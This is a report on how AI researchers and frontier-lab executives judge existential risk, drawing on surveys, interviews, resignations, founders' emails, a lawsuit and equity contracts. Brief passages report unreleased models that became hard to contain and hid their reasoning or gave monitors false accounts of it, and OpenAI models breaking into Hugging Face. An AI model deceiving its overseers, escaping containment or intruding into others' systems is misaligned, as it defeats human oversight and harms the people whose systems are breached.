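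Most participants answered one question, chosen at random from three, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

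The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. The median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of losing control brought a particular disaster to mind.

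A gap of five percentage points between executives and engineers would therefore mean little unless both groups had answered exactly the same question. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment that found a far bigger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

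Beliefs about AI's capabilities and beliefs about its risks can also change independently. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave AI an even chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both surveys did not change. This is another reason not to treat Anthropic's poll as evidence of how worried its respondents are about risk.

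About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In September 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, a research director at the Pew Research Center, about Pew's surveys of AI experts and the American public. The interview's summary describes a "night and day" gap between wary citizens and optimistic insiders. Many of those insiders could have thought that AI would probably go well while also seeing a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction.

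Researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those asked, 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 38% something faster and 27% no change.

These figures are now three years old, and they can't be used to compare leaders with staff. Only people who had published research at one of the six venues were invited, which would have excluded chief executives such as Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, as well as many of the engineers who build products at the labs. The headline figures also combine company scientists with professors and students.

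### Do people worry more because they know more?

Grace and colleagues noticed that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined this link. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

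Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
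| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry professionals gave fairly similar answers, and both groups differed greatly from the safety researchers. But the groups were very small. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, and the industry figures fit a group of 14. Field did not report separate results for frontier labs or executives, and "industry" could include engineers at any company that uses machine learning.

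Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. About 63% of participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure.) People who knew less about such ideas were more likely to think that AI would remain a controllable tool and that the risks were overstated.

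This could be because learning about safety research makes people worry, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from an AI safety fellowship, which someone who thought the risks were negligible would probably not have joined.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, provide some evidence that hearing the arguments affects people's estimates of the risk. They surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of extinction or severe disempowerment afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

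Before the talk, though, audience members who knew more about the subject were no more worried than the rest. Soares, one of the two researchers, also gave the talk, and people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it.

If the link Field found between knowing basic AI safety ideas and worrying more is causal, it could explain why a product engineer worries less than a safety researcher. It is a less convincing explanation for a calm chief executive, since Altman and Amodei have both written about the dangers of superhuman AI and certainly know the basic ideas. Executives might still fall behind on their own companies' latest test results, but Field did not measure knowledge of those.

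### Surveys of people who already worry

Kestin and Soares used the risk question from Grace and colleagues, but added that respondents should assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median AI researcher in 2023 had answered 5%, while the median member of the Harvard audience, asked before the talk, chose the band from 40% to 60%. The extra assumption and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the difference. The audience was also self-selected, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book on AI risk.

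The same problem affects surveys of leaders in AI safety. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

That 25% should not be treated as the view of technical staff at the labs. People mostly become leaders in AI safety because they think the danger is serious, and an engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to build a career on it or receive an invitation. Many of these leaders work for non-profits or study policy, so they don't represent lab leadership either. Comparing their median with a chief executive's public estimate would provide almost no evidence about whether rank at a lab affects belief.

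### Interviews with frontier-lab scientists

The most direct evidence about life inside the labs comes from the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). They invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that automates AI research. In August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The 11 current and former frontier lab employees were all research scientists, so the study can't compare staff with executives.

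Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts the number who saw it as a serious or primary risk at 14, based on a chart in the same study. The two counts may come from different methods. Field alone identified the main themes in the transcripts, while Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted answers into categories for the charts. If the total can shift by six people, the study is too small and its categories too loose for precise comparisons between groups.

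One clear difference was that scientists at frontier labs mostly saw a fairly direct path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. One former lab scientist attributed this to seeing rapid progress first-hand. Others mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. Sceptics added that labs have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do because they answer to investors.

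All the current lab scientists said their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders were aware of the worries and would "bring them up on their own". Another said the discussions were "encouraged by the top", whereas people at universities feared they could lose funding for raising the subject. A PhD student said an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

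If these accounts are typical, university researchers may have felt more pressure to hide their worries about this subject than researchers at the labs did. That fits poorly with the idea that lab executives privately share their staff's fears but try to keep the subject quiet. Executives could still be talking frankly to staff and more reassuringly to customers or senators. Talk of self-improving AI can also excite people as well as frighten them, and a leader who raises it may be telling employees how important their work is.

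But the evidence is thin. Only two lab scientists described their leaders this way, both had volunteered for an interview, and neither said how likely any executive thought a catastrophe was. Both spoke about a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic sold its shares.

Only three of the 25 interviewees raised the conflict between commercial incentives and safety as a risk of automated research, although ten thought that financial pressure would push labs to release such systems to the public. A start-up founder said that many researchers worried mainly about superintelligence, while the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Executives and scientists could therefore have different daily worries even if they thought disaster equally likely. But the founder was describing the labs as an outsider, and the interviewers did not ask anyone for a probability.

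## Resignations, leaks and private messages

No one has surveyed lab executives about their private estimates of the risk, so outsiders rely on people who worked with them and on old messages that a lawsuit made public. The insiders contradict each other. In September 2026 a departing researcher said executives were more afraid than they let on, and in November several employees said executives had lost touch with the danger.

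### What Coxon said about executives

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Most of the coverage focused on his warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. According to Axios, he also wrote that "many executives and senior researchers" choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he heard "the same people express fear privately".

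This is a direct claim that people misrepresented their views in public, and executives had a reason to hold back. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about doom, though another investor thought the company's warnings were credible.

But Coxon named nobody and gave no example of an executive saying one thing in private and another in public. Some leaders were speaking bluntly by then. Two days before his post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

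Coxon's accusations were narrower than many headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help justify pushing ahead. That sounds like motivated reasoning. People who want to keep building benefit from believing that their rivals are dangerous, so they may not examine that belief closely. But they would be hard to distinguish from people who have good reason to fear their rivals.

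Coxon lost money by resigning, because Anthropic employees' stock vests after six months and he left after four. If he had only wanted attention, he could have posted the same thread in November and kept the shares. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, which was unlikely to raise the value of that equity. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but after only four months at Anthropic, he may not have spoken to many of its executives.

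### His contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic

According to the business news site CTech, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI kept building AI because they did not grasp the stakes, while those at Anthropic did but kept building because they believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

If he is right, the same argument would not persuade both groups. An OpenAI engineer who has never thought much about extinction might change her mind after learning more about the risk, but an Anthropic engineer who already accepts the risk would have to be convinced that stopping is safer than letting a rival win.

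The July petition fits Coxon's comparison, since Anthropic's staff signed it at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. But some people at OpenAI had clearly thought about the stakes. The news site Zeteo listed Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams of OpenAI's technical staff among the insiders who agreed with Coxon's warning, along with Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that she also thought the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

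Coxon said "many", so these people don't contradict him. His impression of OpenAI may also have been out of date. If he had been at Anthropic for four months, he left OpenAI in about May, before its models broke into Hugging Face. Colleagues who weren't worried in the spring could have become worried by September.

### Hubinger, Marks and the claim about seniority

Within hours, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to TechSpot (2026), he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce.

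The Next Web called Hubinger "a serving executive", but he leads a research team rather than the company. It also pointed out that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's forecast. The estimate doesn't show that he disagreed with Amodei, his chief executive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set it beside Amodei's figure of 25%, which is higher but covers more outcomes than extinction.

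Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic, then wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The original post is by Marks, as Nolan reports, but TechSpot attributes it to Coxon and may have confused it with Coxon's remark about executives' private fears. Coxon had worked at two labs and had just left the second, whereas Marks still worked at Anthropic. Marks wrote in a personal capacity about "AI developers" in general.

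Marks described both leaders and staff as worried, with leaders somewhat more so, and said many staff "desperately want to slow down". If he is right, the simple picture of worried staff and complacent bosses is wrong, and the main conflict would be between what leaders believe and what their companies do. Marks thought companies carried on because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing less responsible developers.

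But a link between seniority and worry would not show that seniority makes people worry. A lab might start with 100 employees, 80 of whom are very worried about catastrophe, and later hire 900 more, of whom 360 are very worried. If the early employees hold all the senior jobs and the later ones all the junior jobs, 80% of senior people and 40% of junior people will be very worried, even if nobody's views have changed. This could easily have happened at Anthropic, whose founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). It is less likely to have happened at Meta, whose founder spent years dismissing such fears.

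Marks's post is also one person's impression. He gave no numbers and didn't say which senior people he had in mind. Since he leads safety research, the senior colleagues he knows best probably work on safety too, and may be more worried than the heads of sales or finance. He named only Anthropic as his employer, so he may have known much less about Google or xAI.

He had little obvious reason to invent the claim. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an employee hoping to please his managers would probably have kept quiet that week. David Sacks, by then chair of the president's science council, responded to Coxon by demanding that Anthropic halt the sale until someone had investigated. According to The Next Web, an Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" as well as its benefits.

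Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But he, Hubinger and Marks were all responding to the same post, so they are not three independent witnesses. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and warns that a post's reach does not make it more credible.

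Once Coxon had spoken, it was probably safer for his colleagues to speak too. Zeteo said the insiders who replied sounded as if they had been "holding it in". That may be true of some of them, but not of Marks, who had already signed the July petition.

### The report that executives were out of touch

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills published a much less flattering account of executives. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the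 companies to stop training new models.

Multiple employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models said they feared executives would put profits first.

The article had more than two dozen sources overall, but it describes those who criticised the executives only as "multiple" employees, which could mean three or twenty. Going by Andrew Trask's count of petition signers, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 15,000 employees between them that summer, so even 25 critics would be fewer than one in 500. Readers also can't tell whether the critics worked at both companies or on a single team.

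Anonymity lets employees criticise their bosses without risking their jobs, and a reporter who talks to many of them can check one account against another. But an anonymous source who exaggerates faces no consequences, whereas Coxon put his name to his claims and gave up his shares.

Neither company's reply addressed whether its executives were out of touch. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might move more slowly or hold back, even at its own expense. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. This is better evidence than a promise, though it is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up without knowing how long the delay lasted.

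Marks and the November sources may have been talking about different risks. A chief executive could put the chance of disaster from superintelligence at 25% and still know little about how the company's newest model behaved in last week's tests. A researcher who had just watched that model deceive its monitors might reasonably call him out of touch, even if her own estimate of disaster was only 10%.

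Employees may also be guessing at executives' beliefs from their actions. If a researcher recommends holding a model back and her boss releases it anyway, she may think he doesn't understand the danger, even if he does and has other reasons for releasing it.

The sources said executives had *become* out of touch, so the change may have come after September. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. If the people closest to the models became more frightened during the autumn and executives did not, Marks's post could have been accurate when he wrote it but out of date by November.

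### Why earlier insiders left

Executives' priorities were also the main complaint when Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, in the best-known resignation of that year. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lichtenberg recalls. Leike was accusing the company of neglecting the risk, but its leaders could have neglected it without thinking it was small.

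Ilya Sutskever, who had led the same safety team with Leike, also resigned that week, after disputes over how much priority to give safety. But in his farewell message he expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, which gave the public a very different impression from the one Leike gave. Perhaps the two really disagreed, or perhaps Sutskever was being polite.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what the company considered fit to publish. If he was right, OpenAI's publications from that time would make its researchers look less worried than they were. He was partly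 guessing when he said that others had left for similar reasons. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, revealed in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and called the race to build artificial general intelligence a risky gamble. That week Sam Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", meaning the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases, according to Fortune (2025). Both men were reacting to competition, but only Adler publicly expressed alarm about it. Altman may also have been worried, but as chief executive he had good reason to sound cheerful when OpenAI had just lost its lead in the headlines.

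In February 2026, several more insiders made the news within days of each other, in stories such as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. They had little in common:

- Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, according to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He wrote that "the world is in peril", but from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not just from AI or bioweapons, as Gizmodo reported. He left partly to write poetry.
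- A researcher resigned from OpenAI because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users, according to the radio station KFGO.
- OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".
- Hieu Pham, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." But KFGO reported that the post alluded to widespread job losses.

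None of these cases, as reported, clearly involves someone leaving a lab because they thought AI would cause human extinction. Counting all four as warnings of catastrophe would greatly exaggerate how many insiders gave such warnings. Axios noted that most people at the companies remained optimistic that they could steer AI without harming society.

Staff who think their executives are handling the risk well don't resign over it, so those who have spoken out mostly already disagreed with their company. The public record could therefore look much the same whether Leike spoke for most of his colleagues or for a handful. Former employees are also freer to speak than current ones. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk openly about the risks. But until the spring of 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts restricted what even former staff could say. Some worried people may therefore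 never have spoken.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Readers can use private messages to check executives' public statements without relying on unhappy colleagues. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 over the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's non-profit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails released through the case and OpenAI's replies to it. OpenAI's own selection includes a June 2017 message from Musk, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports the co-founders' warning to him later that year.

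| Date | Private message | Public statement from about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk: humanity will almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" | Altman's blog, early 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity, and governments should regulate it |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to the other founders: it is "totally OK to not share the science" | Founders praise open-source AI in interviews |
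| 22 February 2016 | Musk to Brockman: DeepMind is causing him "extreme mental stress" | Musk's reply to a *New York Times* query, April 2016: no one company or person should control AI |
| 13 June 2017 | Musk: find the cheapest way to make sure computing power "is not a constraint" | Musk to state governors, July 2017: AI is a fundamental risk to civilisation |
| September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman to Musk: he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" | OpenAI, February 2018: Musk is leaving the board to avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work |

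In 2015, Altman was about as worried in private as in public. He told Musk in an email that they would "aggressively support all regulation", which fits what he had written on his blog. He also argued for building AI despite the danger, because someone would do it anyway and it had better not be Google. Coxon heard much the same argument at Anthropic eleven years later.

Altman planned the timing of his public statements. On 24 June 2015 he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a message such as "now that we are doing this" and explaining that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. This would have made an old concern look new without hiding how worried he was.

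The founders were less frank about openness. In January 2016 Musk forwarded a complaint that they were promoting open-source AI even though it might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

That March, however, Brockman wrote in a draft answer to a *Wired* fact checker that it "might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the draft. The founders were therefore willing to tell a journalist that they might become less open for safety reasons, but Brockman's draft left out the part about recruitment.

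The most serious private fears were often about who would control AI. Musk worried about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", while Sutskever and Brockman worried about Musk having control. On 20 September 2017, during the same dispute, they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and told him they had not been able to trust his judgment fully, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The public heard none of this at the time. When Musk left the board five months later, OpenAI mentioned Tesla but not the argument about control.

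Before OpenAI had any revenue, its founders also discussed how money could distort people's judgment. Altman wanted to give researchers a financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", to remove some of the conflict of interest. On 20 November 2015, Musk objected that paying them partly in shares of Y Combinator, Altman's start-up investment firm, "muddies the alignment of incentives".

Both sides in the case had reasons to release some messages and not others. In March 2024, OpenAI published an email in which Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," according to Fortune (2024). The email helped OpenAI by showing that Musk had wanted to raise enormous sums. The messages OpenAI published later included Altman's November 2015 proposal to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's lawyers had more use for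 messages that made Altman and Brockman look greedy. An email in which an executive calmly estimated the chance of extinction might have helped neither side, and so could have gone unreleased.

Altman's private emails to Musk in 2015 may not show exactly what he believed. Altman wanted Musk's money and support, and Musk was already well known for fearing AI, so Altman had good reason to emphasise safety.

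### What executives said in court

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 12 May, Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way for OpenAI to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In 2015, he had wanted to keep researchers' rewards separate from what they built. The cost of computing had risen enormously since then, so he could have changed his mind for good reasons, but his testimony was also the answer that best served his defence.

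Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and to have that control pass to his children after his death. Each man told the court that the other was after money or power. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about both of them.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most discussion of catastrophic risk out of the trial between Musk and OpenAI, which limited what executives could be asked about it under penalty of perjury. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. She had already barred estimates of the likelihood of extinction when Musk's lawyer tried to ask an expert witness, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, about the risk in general terms. OpenAI objected, and she ruled that out too.

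Musk's lawyer thought it ironic that a company which claimed to care about safety did not want the jury to hear about extinction. OpenAI's objection is weak evidence of what its leaders believed, because defence lawyers try to keep out anything that might frighten a jury. But it shows that a company can warn the public about a danger and still try to keep the subject out of court when it might lose money.

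On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned their early promises.

The emails about safety mostly date from before OpenAI had a product to sell, so they are weak evidence of whether commercial success changed what executives said in private. The trial also produced some later messages, including a 2022 exchange about money rather than catastrophic risk. Musk told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation felt like a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad," as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Altman then pointed out that Musk had turned down the equity OpenAI offered him.

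## Pay, contracts and dismissal: what speaking costs leaders and staff

Musk was rich enough to turn down equity in OpenAI, but most people at a frontier lab take a large part of their pay in equity. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel departing employees' equity if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. Researchers, like executives, therefore have money at stake when they talk about risk. But the two groups can lose it in different ways, and some researchers are so hard to replace that they risk very little.

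### What founders and staff own

The best figures on employee equity come from Anthropic's listing. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. Each option was worth about $80 when the company went public at $83 a share. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total value of this equity at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

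The typical employee had much less than the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early hires held more than $100 million. If about half the staff held more than $10 million, the median was close to $10 million, about a quarter of the average. These numbers come from models because Anthropic does not publish what each person owns. Fore gives a lower count of at least 400 for the group above $100 million.

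Each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. They have sold very little so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that they realised nearly $2 billion from the listing, or about 1.4% of their combined stake. That matches the value of the 23.6 million shares that existing holders were selling, according to Anthropic (2026).

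Other employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 results. More than half of a typical holding would therefore stay tied to the share price for longer.

OpenAI has not gone public, but its staff have had several chances to sell shares. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) describes the main employee share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's most recent sale, the company itself bought shares from current and former employees instead of bringing in outside investors. Anthropic's sale, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February, was smaller than investors wanted.

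| Date | Sellers | Amount sold | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic staff | Less than the $5–6 billion investors wanted to buy | At least $350 billion |
| August 2026 | Current and former OpenAI staff | About $7 billion | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's co-founders, in the listing | Nearly $2 billion | $1.5 trillion |

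One possible reason for the small sale at Anthropic is that staff expected a better price after the listing. If so, they were right, since the company's valuation more than quadrupled in nine months. (The price of each share rose by less, because Anthropic issued new ones.)

A share sale changes how much staff risk financially by speaking out. An engineer who has just sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose her job. A month earlier, she would have had good reason to avoid anything that might delay the sale, annoy whoever decides who can take part, or lower the price. If money keeps staff quiet, they should be quietest just before a sale. Anthropic's staff don't fit that pattern well, because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks published their warnings ten weeks before the listing.

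### What executives have to consider

Investors treat a chief executive's words as information about the company. If a frightening interview with Anthropic's chief executive knocked 1% off the company's share price, each co-founder would lose about $200 million on paper, including $40 million they plan to keep. The average employee would lose $440,000. An engineer who said the same thing would be much less likely to move the price, so she would be unlikely to cost herself or her colleagues money.

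Executives also have to think about customers and regulators. If a chief executive says AI systems could kill people, a hospital about to buy one from the company may ask why, and a regulator may ask why the company is still selling them.

Securities law adds more constraints when a company lists its shares. Before it can sell them to the public, US law restricts what it may say to promote them, and lawyers often tell employees as well as executives to avoid discussing the company's prospects. Once the shares trade, executives may not give important information to favoured investors before the public has it. These rules make executives careful about what they say, but reassurance isn't always the safer choice, because a company can also get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk, as Anthropic's prospectus shows.

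Amodei has more protection from unhappy investors than most chief executives. The founders hold a voting majority, and Anthropic told investors that a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Employees get a special class of stock that lets them vote on a few subjects. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Staff therefore have a small formal say in who runs the company, but only alongside the founders.

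An ordinary engineer has no such protection. Employment in California is "at will", which means a manager can dismiss her without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose duty was to the company's non-profit mission, fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding his return and threatening to move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

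The signers had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so employees could expect to be offered roughly three times what their shares had been worth at the start of the year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if Altman stayed away and the best researchers followed him.

Altman had told the Senate in May that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so many of his employees had a larger direct stake in the share sale than he did.

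But money is only one explanation for the letter. Many of the signers were loyal to Altman and to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. They also had reasons to distrust the board, which gave no example of what Altman had failed to disclose and went through two interim chief executives in three days. The signers complained that directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission", which could have alarmed even employees with no shares.

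Some signers also felt pressure from colleagues. Business Insider reported the following month that long-serving employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and started calling others late on the Sunday night to ask them to sign. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire Altman, later said staff feared retaliation if they opposed him. Toner had an interest in playing down support for Altman, but fear of standing out is plausible when more than nine in ten colleagues have signed.

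Comparing signing rates among people with different amounts of equity would help separate these explanations. If new employees with nothing to sell signed at the same rate as people with large holdings, the share sale probably mattered little. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it might not show much because so few people refused to sign.

Ilya Sutskever's signature is hard to explain by money alone. He had voted as a director to remove Altman, though he was also a co-founder with plenty to lose if the company collapsed. He said he deeply regretted his part in the board's action and had never meant to harm OpenAI. He could have signed out of concern for his shares, his colleagues or his eight years of work.

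The letter shows that OpenAI's employees could not be treated as neutral witnesses to their company's affairs. It doesn't show that they cared more about money than safety, because the board had not told them that Altman's dismissal was about safety. Less than a year later, only about 1% of employees publicly backed SB 1047 against the company's wishes.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Employees who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned. The company paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested over time, which normally means that they belong to the employee for good. At OpenAI they came with conditions that most staff discovered only when they resigned, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024:

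1. The departing employee received a "general release", a contract giving up legal claims against OpenAI. The documents gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units.
2. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, so signing it meant never criticising OpenAI, even using public information.
3. It also forbade the person to reveal that the agreement existed.
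4. The company gave some people only seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.
5. OpenAI could exclude former employees from future share sales. The units did not trade on any exchange, so people who could not take part had almost no way to turn them into money.

The secrecy clause made it especially hard for outsiders to tell why a former researcher said nothing. She might have been content, or she might have signed a contract she was not allowed to mention. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had demanded this promise "under threat of losing millions of dollars in vested equity".

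Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. His refusal and his public hints about it helped make the agreements public.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained powers to take back vested equity, some of them signed by Altman. The signatures made his account harder to believe, though he might have signed without reading closely.

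Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's contracts had illegally discouraged staff from talking to the authorities.

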